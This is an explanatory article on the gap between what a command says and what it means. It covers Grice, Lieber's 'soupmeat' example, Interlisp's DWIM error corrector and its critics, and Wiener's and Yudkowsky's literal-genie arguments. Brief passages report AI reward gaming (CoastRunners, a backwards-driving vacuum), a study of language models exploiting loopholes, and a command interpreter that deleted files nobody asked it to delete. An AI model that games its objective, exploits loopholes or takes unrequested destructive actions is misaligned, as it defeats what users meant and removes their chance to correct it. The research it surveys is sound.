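# Literal and intended readings of commands, from Interlisp's DWIM to language models

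## What is the difference between what a command says and what it means?

A person or machine can carry out a command as worded or as meant. The *literal reading* is what the words or code state, regardless of what the speaker evidently wanted. The *intended meaning* is what the speaker was trying to get done, including any unstated conditions. Lawyers and philosophers argued over the difference long before programmers did. Programmers encountered it around 1970 in DWIM ("do what I mean"), a facility of the Interlisp programming system that guessed at and corrected their errors. Early writers on AI safety illustrated it with the literal genie, an imagined machine powerful enough to grant a wish exactly as specified and so bring about something the wisher did not want. Today's language models usually infer what people mean, and researchers disagree about whether this has solved the old problem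 or shifted it elsewhere.

Much of what a command means lies outside its words. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone telling him to "shew the children a game". He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person objects that he did not mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have had the exclusion of dice in mind when he gave the order. He does not answer, but the answer is clearly no, because the speaker probably never thought about dice and his complaint is still fair. So an intended meaning need not be a fuller sentence that the speaker composed silently and then shortened.

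The other case comes from the jurist Francis Lieber's *Legal and Political Hermeneutics*, which dates from the 1830s. Judge Richard Posner quoted the passage in a 2013 opinion, and the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reprints it. A housekeeper gives a servant some money and says "fetch some soupmeat". Lieber counts eight things the servant has to infer. He should go now, or as soon as his other work allows. The money is for the meat and is not a present. He should buy the kind of meat the house normally uses for soup, the best he can get at a fair price, from the usual butcher or a stall nearby. He should return the change and let nothing disagreeable or harmful get into the meat on the way home. The meat is for the family, not for him.

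Lieber then went further, arguing that the housekeeper could not have ruled out misunderstanding by reciting all eight conditions, because each would have needed further conditions. He blamed such attempts for the endless repetition in English statutes, and thought that adding detail could make a twisted reading easier. As the blog points out, this does not settle how much detail a particular contract or statute should have. More words often help, but if Lieber is right, every command requires some judgment from the person receiving it. Wittgenstein was less troubled by this. He wrote that "Stand roughly here" may work perfectly well, and that an explanation only has to prevent the misunderstandings that would occur without it, not every one that somebody could imagine.

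### How a hearer gets from words to meaning

The British philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of how hearers get from what a speaker says to what the speaker means. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) separated what a speaker *says*, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker *implicates*, or conveys without saying (an implicature). In one of his examples, a driver beside a stranded car says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has not said that the garage is open, but his answer would be irrelevant if he thought it was shut, so the driver can infer that it is open, or at least may be.

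The driver's inference rests on what Grice called the cooperative principle, which is that speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. He divided this into more specific maxims: speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear.

Grice admitted that he had stated his maxims as if people talked only to exchange information, and that the scheme needed widening to cover directing what others do. He also gave examples of the same expectations in practical help. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. This is probably his most useful example for thinking about commands, because it shows that a helper can fail by giving too much as well as too little. A helper *overreaches* by going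 well beyond the request on a generous guess about what would please.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) illustrates implicature with the request "Could you close the door?" Read literally, this is a question about ability, and "yes" is a complete answer. Grice's general pattern for working out an implicature applies to this request roughly as follows.

1. The speaker has asked whether the hearer is able to close the door.
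2. Nothing suggests that the speaker has stopped cooperating.
3. The speaker can see that the hearer is able to do it, so a "yes" would tell her nothing new. The question has a point only if she wants the door closed.
4. She knows that the hearer can work this out.
5. She has done nothing to stop the hearer from thinking it.
6. So she is asking the hearer to close the door.

The fifth step allows for *cancelling*. The speaker can withdraw the request without contradiction by adding "I don't want it shut, I'm only wondering if you can reach it from there". In the petrol case, "but I don't know whether it is open" has the same effect. A speaker can't take back the literal content of a sentence so easily, so cancelling gives a rough test of which parts of a command are in the words and which parts the hearer has added. "Fetch some soupmeat, and keep the change" removes one of Lieber's eight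 conditions and leaves the other seven in place.

Grice did not think people go through these steps every time. He required only that a hearer *could* replace the intuition with an argument, so on his account a machine need not reason this way to reach the right reading. Linguists also disagree about the mechanism. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson derive the maxims from a more general principle of relevance, while Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone argue that linguistic rules govern most of what Grice attributed to reasoning about the speaker. This dispute matters little for following commands, because on any of these accounts the hearer closes the door.

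Grice lists what a hearer needs to work out what a speaker means, including the conventional meaning of the words, the context, background knowledge, and the assumption that both parties have all of this available and know that they do. A servant in his first week lacks some of that background knowledge, such as which butcher the family uses. Grice also noticed that several different suppositions may each make sense of a remark, which leaves what the speaker conveyed somewhat indeterminate.

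Sometimes a command is indeterminate because the speaker has not settled what they mean. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) notes that people ordinarily start speaking before they have fully worked out their message, and that others can usually detect this only afterwards, when the speaker revises heavily or cannot explain what the request was. What Wittgenstein's speaker meant ruled out dice, though he had never thought of them, but someone who asks for "something nice for the living room" may not yet mean anything definite enough to decide between a lamp and a rug. Such a command is *underspecified*, meaning that even with its context, it leaves open two or more courses of action that matter to the speaker.

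### Slips, unsaid conditions and regretted requests

The wording of a command can differ from what the speaker wants in several ways, which have different remedies. Suppose an office worker asks a software assistant to delete some invoices.

She might type "delete the 2025 invoices" when she means 2024. This is a *slip*, a command whose wording is not what the speaker intended. In *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983), the psychologist Donald Norman defined slips more broadly, as actions of any kind in which the user's intention was proper but the result did not conform to it. To repair a slip in a command, the assistant has to recover the words she meant to type. DWIM was designed to correct errors of this kind.

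Or she might type "delete the 2024 invoices", exactly as she meant to, and assume that the ones in an ongoing tax dispute will stay. Correcting the wording won't help, because no word is wrong. The assistant needs some knowledge of what invoices are for and what she is trying to achieve. The soup meat and the dice are also examples of this case, the *unsaid condition*.

Suppose a user tells an assistant to delete all the invoices, and she means to include the disputed ones because she wrongly believes the dispute is over. An assistant that deletes them all has understood her correctly, but she will regret the request. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) classes an error like hers as a mistake rather than a slip. A mistake is an error of conscious decision, or what Norman calls an "error of intention".

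One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine how the person who gave the command would react to the result. After a slip, she would say "that isn't what I meant to type"; after a missed condition, "that isn't what I meant"; and after a regretted request, "that is what I meant, and I wish I hadn't". The last two can be hard to distinguish. The story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat, fits either one. If he would have said "well, not the food, obviously" when asked beforehand about dinner, he left a condition unsaid. If he really wanted everything to turn to gold and had not thought about meals, his request was a mistake.

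### Where "what I mean" stops

People sometimes regret their requests, which raises the question of how far a machine should go beyond the meaning of an order. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, distinguished six possible answers. An AI system could align with a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, or values.

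A servant who follows *instructions* in the narrow sense might bring back any meat that would make soup, on any day. Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among researchers that artificial agents should not be this literal. A servant who follows the housekeeper's *intentions* fills in Lieber's eight conditions. Even this is difficult for a machine. Gabriel writes that it may require a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning.

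If the servant goes by *revealed preferences*, he buys chicken because he has noticed that the family finishes its chicken and leaves its beef. From this point on, he is no longer interpreting the order. Gabriel objects that many different goals would explain the same behaviour, and that everyday choices are a poor guide to what people want in rare situations such as emergencies. He also objects that people may choose things that harm them, want things that would leave others worse off, or have learned to want little because they never had much. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the same concern about software that learns from clicks, since a person can click on a link without benefiting from it or caring about what it leads to.

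*Informed preferences* are what the housekeeper would want if she were rational and knew the facts. If the servant has heard that her dinner guests cancelled and she has not, he buys nothing. Following informed preferences avoids many errors, but a rational and well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. *Interests* are what is objectively good for her. If the doctor has warned the household off meat, the servant returns with leeks. Gabriel objects that something can be in a person's interest without the person being entitled to it, as with theft. *Values* concern what the agent morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. A servant in a community that condemns killing animals might refuse the errand. Gabriel prefers an approach based on moral principles of this kind, partly because they can let a person direct the agent within fixed limits, though he grants that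 someone has to choose the principles.

The servant with the leeks understood the housekeeper and overruled her. Following intentions instead of literal instructions deals with slips and unstated conditions, but no improvement in interpretation can deal with a request that someone meant and later regrets. Anyone who builds a machine to prevent such regrets gives it some say over what people ought to want. That can be justified, and Gabriel himself argues for limits on the role of intentions because people form harmful and misinformed ones, but the justification can't be that the machine is doing what the person meant.

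Interpreting a command cannot always be separated from understanding values. An order to "do what is best for everyone" refers to values directly, so nobody can interpret it without some grasp of them. Current training methods can also blur the difference between values and other preferences. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) observes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgments of their answers, treats all feedback alike, whether it expresses a deep moral commitment or a passing taste.

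### Understanding, acting and asking

Even a machine that only has to do what the speaker meant can fail in three ways. It may not work out what the speaker meant, it may work that out but not be disposed to act on it, or it may understand and be disposed to help but misjudge whether to go ahead or check first.

People can understand what a command means and still not do it. *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior*, by Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues, describes people who exploit a loophole as understanding what the other person intends but choosing a different reading that the words still allow. Earlier work suggests that they do this when their goals conflict with the other person's and the consequences of both giving in and refusing would be too bad. *Learning Loopholes*, a set of four studies with 733 participants, found that this behaviour emerges at around age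 five or six, and that children expect less trouble for it than for plain disobedience.

A machine that returns a uselessly literal result may not have understood the intended meaning, and Murthy and colleagues warn that it is anthropomorphism to assume it did. To find out, an experimenter has to measure comprehension separately from behavior, as *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) set out to do. In one experiment, a language model holds a number of objects and is told to keep as many as possible but to comply with a user's request. The user asks for "some". Handing over several counts as compliance, handing over none as refusal, and handing over exactly one as exploiting the loophole. The researchers tested separately whether the model understood what the user wanted.

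Even a hearer who understands well and wants to help must choose between acting and asking. A servant who asked eight questions about the soup meat would be more trouble than help. Wittgenstein imagined a man who always checks that no abyss has opened behind his front door before he goes through it. He conceded that the man might one day be right, but argued that being able to imagine a doubt does not mean that we are in doubt. When a command is underspecified, however, the hearer may have nothing to infer because the speaker has not made up her mind, and a question may prompt her to decide. A question also helps with requests that the speaker would regret. "The tax dispute is still open; delete these anyway?" gives the office worker the missing fact and lets her decide.

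The requests discussed so far are words addressed to a hearer who can consult the context and the speaker's purpose. An *objective*, by contrast, is the quantity that a system is built or trained to increase, and training reinforces whatever behaviour raises it. Gabriel describes an agent that was trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners and circled endlessly, scoring well but never finishing the race. He discusses this example under instructions, next to Midas, although the agent had no sentence to misread.

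## How did Interlisp's DWIM guess what programmers meant, and why was it distrusted?

The computer scientist Warren Teitelman wrote DWIM to correct slips, at first mainly his own. Two annoyances gave him the idea. In 1960, when he was starting to program in FORTRAN, the compiler rejected his program because he had misspelled DIMENSION, a word FORTRAN uses to declare arrays, on line 70. He could not see why a compiler that had recognised the word didn't just accept it and continue. In his 2008 memoir, *History of Interlisp*, he compared the machine to a parent sending a child to his room for making a mistake. Years later, he was working at a teletype, a printing terminal, whose keys stuck and doubled his letters. One night it occurred to him that any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have known what he was typing, even without knowing the program's purpose, and he thought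 the computer should be able to do the same.

Sources date DWIM anywhere from before 1966 to 1970, partly because they are dating different things. The phrase is older than the error corrector. Teitelman's 1966 doctoral thesis used "do what I mean" for a symbol in a pattern-matching notation that stood for different things in different contexts. *Background and Acknowledgements*, the historical preface to the 1983 Interlisp manual, dates the error corrector to 1968, in a Lisp system at Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), the research company where Teitelman worked. Teitelman recalled in *A Display Oriented Programmer's Assistant* (1977) that he started work on it in 1969, and wrote in his memoir that it entered BBN's Lisp in 1970.

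The last date is too late for the first version. In a paper from a NATO conference in October 1969, Teitelman showed DWIM at work and reported how users had responded to a cruder predecessor (printed in Buxton and Randell, 1970, *Software Engineering Techniques*). So the first version seems to be from about 1968, and 1970 may be when DWIM moved to BBN's larger PDP-10 computer. The name Interlisp dates only from 1972, when Teitelman went to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto (PARC) and BBN and PARC began to share the work.

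### From a failed lookup to a repair

A Lisp expression is a list in parentheses with the name of a function first, so `(SUB1 N)` subtracts one from N. To run it, the interpreter looks up the function SUB1 and the value of N. If either name was unknown, an ordinary Lisp of the 1960s stopped with an error. BBN's interpreter instead called a function named FAULTEVAL (or, in some cases, its companion FAULTAPPLY). With DWIM off, FAULTEVAL only raised the error. Turning DWIM on replaced it with a version that first looked for a repair. If it found one, the interpreter continued with the repaired expression. If not, the program halted in a "break", a suspended state in which the programmer could fix the problem by hand and resume.

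The *Interlisp-D Reference Manual*, which covers a later version of the system, works through a factorial function with five errors in it. (The factorial of 3 is 3 × 2 × 1, or 6.) The programmer types:

```
(FACT (LAMBDA (N) (COND ((ZEROP N0 1) ((T (ITIMS N (FACCT 9SUB1 N]
```

The intended definition was:

```
(FACT (LAMBDA (N) (COND ((ZEROP N) 1) (T (ITIMES N (FACT (SUB1 N]
```

COND checks its clauses in order and uses the first whose test is true. If N is zero, the answer is 1. Otherwise it is N times the factorial of N − 1 (T stands for "true", so the second clause applies whenever the first fails). The square bracket closes all the open parentheses. The programmer has misspelled ITIMES and FACT, typed an extra parenthesis before the T, and twice missed the shift key, which on this keyboard produced a 0 instead of a right parenthesis and a 9 instead of a left one.

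Interlisp stored the faulty definition without complaint, because it looked up the names only when the function ran. Then the programmer asked for `FACT(3)`, and the interpreter ran into the errors in this order:

| What the interpreter met | What DWIM put there | Grounds for the repair |
|---|---|---|
| `N0` | `N )` | An unknown name containing a 0 suggests an unshifted right parenthesis |
| `((T ...))` | `(T ...)` | A "function" called T suggests a COND clause with misplaced parentheses |
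| `ITIMS` | `ITIMES` | Spelling |
| `FACCT` | `FACT` | Spelling |
| `9SUB1` | `( SUB1` | An unknown name containing a 9 suggests an unshifted left parenthesis |

After the fifth repair, Interlisp printed 6. Computing that result takes four calls to FACT, with 3, 2, 1 and 0, but DWIM had to repair each error only once because it wrote its repairs into the stored definition. Richard Gabriel and Guy Steele, in *Evolution of Lisp*, thought DWIM would not have been much use if it hadn't saved its repairs, since nobody wants to approve the same correction day after day. Interlisp also updated the programmer's file to match.

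DWIM tried its repairs in a fixed order. For an unknown variable, the manual's ten steps come down to these:

1. If the name begins with a quotation mark, treat it as a quoted word.
2. If it looks like CLISP, an optional notation closer to algebra and English, translate it into Lisp, so that `N-1` becomes `(SUB1 N)`.
3. Read a 9 or a 0 as a parenthesis, or an initial 7 as a quotation mark.
4. Try any repair rules that the user has written.
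5. Compare the name with the variables of the function in which it occurs.
6. Compare it with a general list of variables.
7. Give up, and let the error happen.

The list for unknown functions was longer and included the check for a misplaced T and an offer to load the missing function from a file.

DWIM tried spelling correction last, after the repairs that depended on a telltale character. As a result, it first treated a misspelling of a name that properly contained a 9 or a 0 as a parenthesis error. That may be one reason DWIM always prompted the user before making such a repair in a stored function. Another is that a missing parenthesis changes the structure of everything around it, which also made these errors especially unpleasant to fix by hand.

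Several repairs could work on the same line. Gabriel and Steele reproduce a definition containing `IFFN=0 THENN 1 ESLE N*8FACTTORIALNN-1`, which CLISP, DWIM and the spelling corrector between them could turn into a valid factorial function. (The 8 is a left parenthesis, as it was on Teitelman's teletype. DWIM had to change when the keyboards did.)

### Measuring closeness

Most of DWIM's repairs were spelling corrections, which required a list of candidate words and a way to compare them with what the user had typed.

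Interlisp's spelling lists started with its own common names and grew as the user worked. When the user defined or edited a function, or gave a variable a value, Interlisp added the name to a list, so DWIM could correct FACCT to FACT, a name the programmer had invented moments earlier. New names went into a temporary section, which held 30 names on most lists and dropped the oldest when it was full. A name that DWIM had proposed as a correction usually moved to the permanent section, even if the user had rejected the proposal.

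In his 1972 paper *Automated programmering*, Teitelman measured a long session of his own and found that DWIM's spelling corrector compared about five words per search, although its lists typically held 20 to 50. Frequent corrections were at the front of the lists, and the corrector skipped words that were obviously too long or too short. DWIM looked among a function's own variables before trying anything else, so in Teitelman's example, where the unknown variable NN appears in a function whose only argument is N, it guessed N.

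The comparison itself was simple arithmetic:

closeness = 1 − (disagreements ÷ length of the longer word)

A candidate normally needed a closeness of 70%, and it had to be closer than every other candidate.

| Typed | Candidate | Calculation | Closeness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONX | CONS | 1 − 1/4 | 75% | Close enough |
| PRTTYPRNT | PRETTYPRINT | 1 − 2/11 | about 82% | Close enough |
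| CS | CONS | 1 − 2/4 | 50% | Too far apart |
| CONZ | CONS or COND | 1 − 1/4 for each | 75% for each | A tie, so no correction |

CONS and COND are two of the most common functions in Lisp, so the tie was realistic. The manual uses CONX only to illustrate the percentage, but CONX is as close to COND as to CONS, so DWIM would not have corrected it either with both names on the list. DWIM could correct VONS, which is 75% close to CONS but only 50% close to COND.

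DWIM did not count some errors as disagreements, including a doubled letter, a shift mistake and, if nothing else was wrong, two letters in the wrong order. NAD therefore matched AND at 100%. Short words needed this leniency, since one wrong letter in a three-letter word brings the closeness down to 67%. Users could tell DWIM that they typed fast, and it would then ignore transpositions even in combination with other errors. This raised the closeness of IPULX to IPLUS from 60%, which was too low for DWIM to correct, to 80%, which was high enough.

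The formula compares letters and ignores what the expression does. A Lisp programmer who saw `(CONZ X Y)` would probably choose CONS, because CONS joins two things and COND expects a series of clauses. DWIM fell short here of the colleague Teitelman had imagined looking over his shoulder, who knew Lisp but nothing about the program's purpose.

### Permission, silence and undoing

Teitelman first gave users a primitive spelling corrector to experiment with, and his 1969 paper lists what he learned from them. They would accept a corrector only if it measured its own certainty, consulted them more when that certainty was lower, and took more care with significant changes than with trivial ones. They also wanted to be able to specify how much they trusted it, interrupt any correction, and turn the corrector off entirely.

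In the version he then described, each user set a confidence level above which DWIM made corrections outright. Below another, lower level, it asked the user first. In between, it printed what it was about to do, paused for about a second, and went ahead if the user did nothing.

Later manuals describe two modes. In TRUSTING mode, DWIM made most corrections without asking and printed a message about each. In CAUTIOUS mode, the initial setting, it showed the user a proposed change to a stored function and waited for approval. In either mode, DWIM fixed misspellings in a newly typed command without asking, but asked before correcting unshifted parentheses in a stored function. So in the TRUSTING run of the factorial example, the programmer had to approve only the repairs to N0 and 9SUB1.

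If the user did not respond within a set number of seconds, DWIM used the default answer, which for spelling corrections was yes unless the user had changed it. For parentheses it waited three times as long. In the manual's CAUTIOUS run, the programmer doesn't respond about ITIMS or FACCT, so DWIM makes both corrections by default. A user who wanted time to think could press the space bar, and DWIM would wait indefinitely. It was also designed not to treat anything the user had typed ahead as an answer to its question.

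Teitelman remembered the default differently in his memoir, as a yes or a no depending on how close the match was. He also recalled that people often started a computation, went for coffee, and came back to find it complete, with several corrections made. This was convenient when the guesses were right, but it meant that even in CAUTIOUS mode, DWIM could make corrections that nobody had approved if the user was away.

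DWIM sometimes guessed wrong, but users could reverse any of its corrections with UNDO, which Teitelman added to BBN's Lisp in 1970. The system kept a history list that recorded each command and what it had changed. Before a command altered part of a list, for example, the system saved the original contents. A user could reverse one earlier command and keep everything done since, and could also undo an UNDO.

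However, UNDO could not reverse every change. Each basic operation that changed data had two versions, one that saved the information UNDO needed and a faster one that did not. When a user typed an operation directly, the system substituted the undoable version. Inside a program, the programmer chose the version, and might well choose the faster one for an operation repeated thousands of times.

### Commands that did not fail

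DWIM usually acted only when a command failed. If a mistake produced a valid command, the interpreter found every name it looked up and never called FAULTEVAL, the function that invoked DWIM.

Teitelman gave an example of this. A user types a command that removes a property from every member of a list called ELTS. The command runs as written and destroys information, and the user then realises that he meant a different list, ELEMENTS. DWIM could do nothing about this, and Teitelman used the case to argue for UNDO, which let the user reverse the command and then type `USE ELEMENTS FOR ELTS` to repeat it with the right name. The office worker who typed 2025 when she meant 2024 made the same kind of slip, and DWIM would not have caught it.

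DWIM also did not correct many real errors. For example, if a program passed something other than a number to an arithmetic function, Lisp raised an error, and sometimes the cause was a misspelling. But Teitelman thought it was impossible in general to tell when, and DWIM did not check for misspellings in these cases.

Interlisp's developers extended the guessing to a few commands that would otherwise have finished without an error and achieved nothing. In the factorial example, the programmer tries to look at the new function by typing `PRETTYPRNT((FACCT]`. The first misspelling causes an undefined-function error, so DWIM corrects it to PRETTYPRINT. FACCT causes no error, because PRETTYPRINT would have reported that it could not print FACCT and stopped. The developers therefore made PRETTYPRINT call the spelling corrector itself whenever it received the name of a function with no definition.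 The editor did the same. When a user left out a name altogether, Interlisp could fill in the last one the user had referred to, so a user who had just defined a function could type `PP()` to see it.

DWIM could do all of this without knowing what a program was for. Teitelman had noticed that a surprisingly large share of programmers' errors could be corrected without that knowledge, and he built DWIM for those errors. It could not have inferred the office worker's unstated condition about the disputed invoices, and neither could an expert looking over the user's shoulder who hadn't been told about the dispute.

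### Why programmers distrusted it

Some people were delighted with DWIM. One colleague had discussed the project with Teitelman for months, but still rushed into his office in great excitement the first time DWIM corrected an error. When Teitelman expressed surprise, the colleague replied, "Yes, but it really did it!" Teitelman thought its main benefit was helping programmers concentrate. Retyping a word is a small nuisance, but a programmer who is already thinking several steps ahead has to interrupt that train of thought to do it.

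Much of the mockery came from users of MacLisp, the rival dialect from MIT. They complained that DWIM was tuned only to Teitelman's own typing mistakes, and said its name stood for "Do What Teitelman Means". MacLisp, they said, had DDWIDM, short for "Don't Do What I Didn't Mean". Gabriel and Steele, who had both worked with MacLisp, report the complaint without judging whether it was fair. According to FOLDOC's entry *DWIM*, taken from the Jargon File, a collection of hacker slang and lore, DWIM often mishandled other people's typing errors, and some of those people called it "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine".

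This criticism has some basis, since DWIM completely forgave doubled letters, as someone with a sticking teletype would want. But users could change which keys DWIM treated as parentheses, tell it how fast they typed and add their own repair rules, and its spelling lists adapted to each person's work. According to *Automatic Error Correction*, the DWIM chapter of the 1970s Interlisp manual, experience with perhaps fifty users showed that DWIM seldom missed an error it should have corrected and almost never made a wrong correction. It is hard to choose between the two accounts because the critics left mainly jokes, and the statistics Teitelman published in 1972, mostly from sessions by eight users, include the number of spelling corrections but not how many were wrong.

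DWIM also caused more everyday problems. In a Xerox bug report, *DWIM tries to interpret type-in as edit commands*, Sannella (1984) wrote that DWIM was treating ordinary typed input as instructions to the editor. The report lists the effect as "Annoying" and the frequency as every time. Xerox closed the report as fixed three months later.

Other critics thought that correcting errors automatically was wrong in principle because it hides them. In *DWIM reference in Lisp In Small Pieces*, Tim Daly (2023) shared a passage from the textbook *Lisp in Small Pieces* with Interlisp enthusiasts on a mailing list. The passage is about letting Lisp accept expressions such as `(1 + 2)`, with the function in the middle, which DWIM could recover from. According to the passage, such extensions are dangerous because they reduce the number of expressions that count as errors, so mistakes that would have been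 easy to detect go unnoticed.

Larry Masinter, the principal architect of later versions of Interlisp, replied that DWIM usually ran only when Lisp would otherwise have signalled an error, and that it then changed the source code, so the odd expression normally occurred only once. This is a good defence of DWIM's effect on working programs, which it left alone, but I don't think it answers the textbook's point about expressions that ought to fail.

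An unknown name may be a typing error, but it may also mean that the programmer forgot to write a function or loaded the wrong file. If another name is close enough, DWIM's correction removes the warning and leaves a guess in the source code that looks like something the programmer wrote.

Doug McIlroy, one of the developers of Unix, was blunter, writing that "silent correction is a terrible idea" (quoted in Ralph Corderoy, *V9 shell*, 2020). DWIM printed a message for nearly every repair, but a message helps only if the user reads it in time. Another participant in the same exchange described how correction could go wrong. A user tries to move to a directory he wants to empty but ends up in one he wants to keep. His next command is valid, so it runs as written and deletes everything in that directory.

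Teitelman's general answer to such worries, repeated in the manuals, was that even when DWIM is wrong, "no harm is done", because an error had already occurred and the user would have had to step in anyway. If DWIM guessed wrong, the user could interrupt the computation, undo the correction and make the right one by hand. The 1970s manual attributes DWIM's value to this "benign quality". A footnote makes an exception for a correction that starts a destructive computation and loses information before the user can interrupt it. The later manual moves this exception into the main text. Both manuals state that no such incident had yet occurred.

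The best-known story about DWIM comes from the Jargon File, so it is hacker folklore. It concerns a DWIM feature that Teitelman added to a command interpreter at Xerox PARC, not Interlisp's own error corrector. The editor used there named backup files by adding a dollar sign to the original name. One day a programmer typed `delete *$` to free some disk space by deleting every file whose name ended in a dollar sign. There were no backup files, so the interpreter reported that it had found none and was assuming he meant `delete *`. It then began to delete every file on the disk, and he stopped it after losing about half a dozen.

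If the story is true, the no-harm argument fails in this case. It depends on the user having to step in anyway, but this user had no backup files to delete, so his command had already done all he wanted. DWIM's usual threshold would also have ruled out the correction, because `*$` and `*` differ by one character out of two, a closeness of 50%. The interpreter must have used some looser rule.

Interlisp's rules would have done little about the other half of the problem, that deletion is hard to reverse. Whether DWIM asked for confirmation depended mainly on the kind of error and on whether the repair would alter a stored function. It did not ask about a typed command, whether the command printed a file or deleted one. DWIM did check for consequences in one narrow case. Repairing a misplaced T sometimes meant running an expression a second time, and DWIM asked first unless every function involved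 was on a list of functions safe to repeat. A similar check on corrected commands would have stopped `delete *`.

By 1991, even Masinter wrote that DWIM had "fallen into disrepute", although "at the time, it seemed like a good idea." He wrote that no current system would have the audacity to guess what a programmer might have meant by an error.

### From error correction to intent

Teitelman wanted more than a spelling corrector. In his 1972 paper, he called the existing system a first step towards more intelligent helpers. He proposed to work on "representing the intent behind a user request", so that users could be less specific and the system could draw inferences and take more initiative.

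In 1977 he described "do what I mean" as a design philosophy that he and his colleagues had tried to follow throughout Interlisp. His example was a menu in an early window system. If the user pointed to roughly where the menu should go and the menu overlapped other windows there, the system moved it away from them. But if the user gave an exact position, using a separate command, the menu stayed there even if it overlapped. Although nothing had failed, the system treated the user's imprecision as a sign that the exact spot did not matter.

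The name survives in Emacs, a programmable text editor. Its command `comment-dwim` turns the selected lines of a program into comments, or back into code if they are already comments. Another command, `magit-diff-dwim`, shows the changes to whatever the cursor is on. A user who calls one of these commands is asking Emacs to choose an action from the context. The commands have little to do with errors. They have not attracted the same distrust as Interlisp's DWIM, probably because a user who wants no guessing can call a more specific command.

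Users of the Symbolics Lisp Machine, a later computer built for Lisp, also had to ask the machine to guess what they meant. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell learned to program on one. In her December 2022 Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, she recalled that she could type "DWIM" after an error and the machine would try to work out what she had meant. It succeeded surprisingly often. She called the command a "microcosm" of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, because people give machines ambiguous or mistaken instructions and still expect them to do what they meant. Masinter made a similar connection in his 2023 reply to Daly, calling DWIM "the ChatGPT of the day".

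The comparison fits Teitelman's aim better than it fits his program. In one of Mitchell's examples, a programmer wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper, and the robot started driving backwards. The reward was an objective rather than a command, and it worked as he had set it up, so DWIM would have had no error to correct.

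## Why did early AI safety writers compare AI to a literal genie?

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described failures like that of the backward-driving vacuum cleaner as early as 1960, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He was struck by an IBM program that learned to play checkers and, after ten to twenty hours of play and training, could beat the man who had written it. Wiener (1960) thought machines could already go beyond their designers' limits and would often work too fast for anyone to notice a mistake in time.

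His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory runs exactly as programmed, but the owner forgot to account for demand when he set its goal.

Wiener compared such machines to the magic in old stories, which he called "literal-minded". In W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes on a dried paw for £200. His son is then killed by machinery at the factory where he works, and the company offers the parents £200. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, whose preface is dated 1963, Wiener drew the moral that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". Like Lieber's housekeeper, the father left a condition unsaid, in his case that the money must not come from his son's death.

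Wiener's other stories fit this moral less well. The sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, and it does, but he has forgotten the spell that stops it. In the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman opens a jar and frees a jinni who has decided to kill whoever lets him out. The jinni is hostile and neither grants a wish nor misreads one. The fisherman survives by tricking him back into the jar.

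The forgotten spell was important to Wiener's argument, though. People usually reach their goals by feedback, checking their progress and turning back if something looks wrong. They lose that chance with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over. Without such a handle, he wrote, people had better make certain they had given the machine the purpose they really wanted, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

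Wiener was thinking above all of nuclear war. Engineers could not train a machine on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use war games, and the machine might then win "on points" while destroying the country it was defending. The definition of victory would therefore have to include the country's survival. Wiener did not expect failsafe devices to be enough, because engineers can only design them for dangers they have already recognised.

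### The Outcome Pump

In his early writing, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was sceptical of stories in which an AI follows its instructions to the letter and exploits a loophole. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) called these "Devil's Contract" scenarios and judged them "mostly anthropomorphic". In one, people ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and it turns the whole Solar System into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. Yudkowsky replied that the story is effective because everyone in the audience can tell the result is bad. If an AI fully understood how people make such judgments, he thought, its designers might not have to compromise to guard against loopholes.

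Yudkowsky wrote his own wish story, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), which sorts genies into three kinds. A wisher can safely tell the first kind to do whatever the wisher should wish for. No wish is safe with the second kind, and the third is not very powerful or intelligent. His example of the second kind is a device with no mind.

The Outcome Pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If the user sets it for heads and tosses a coin, the coin comes up heads, because the Pump resets every future in which it comes up tails. The user can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset. Suppose this is 99% for heads and 1% for tails. Heads then survives one time in a hundred and tails 99 times in a hundred, so the odds go from 1:1 to 99:1 in favour of tails. In general:

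chance of seeing an outcome ∝ its ordinary chance × its chance of surviving the reset

The Pump can't violate the laws of physics, and if the user asks for something too unlikely, it breaks down before producing it.

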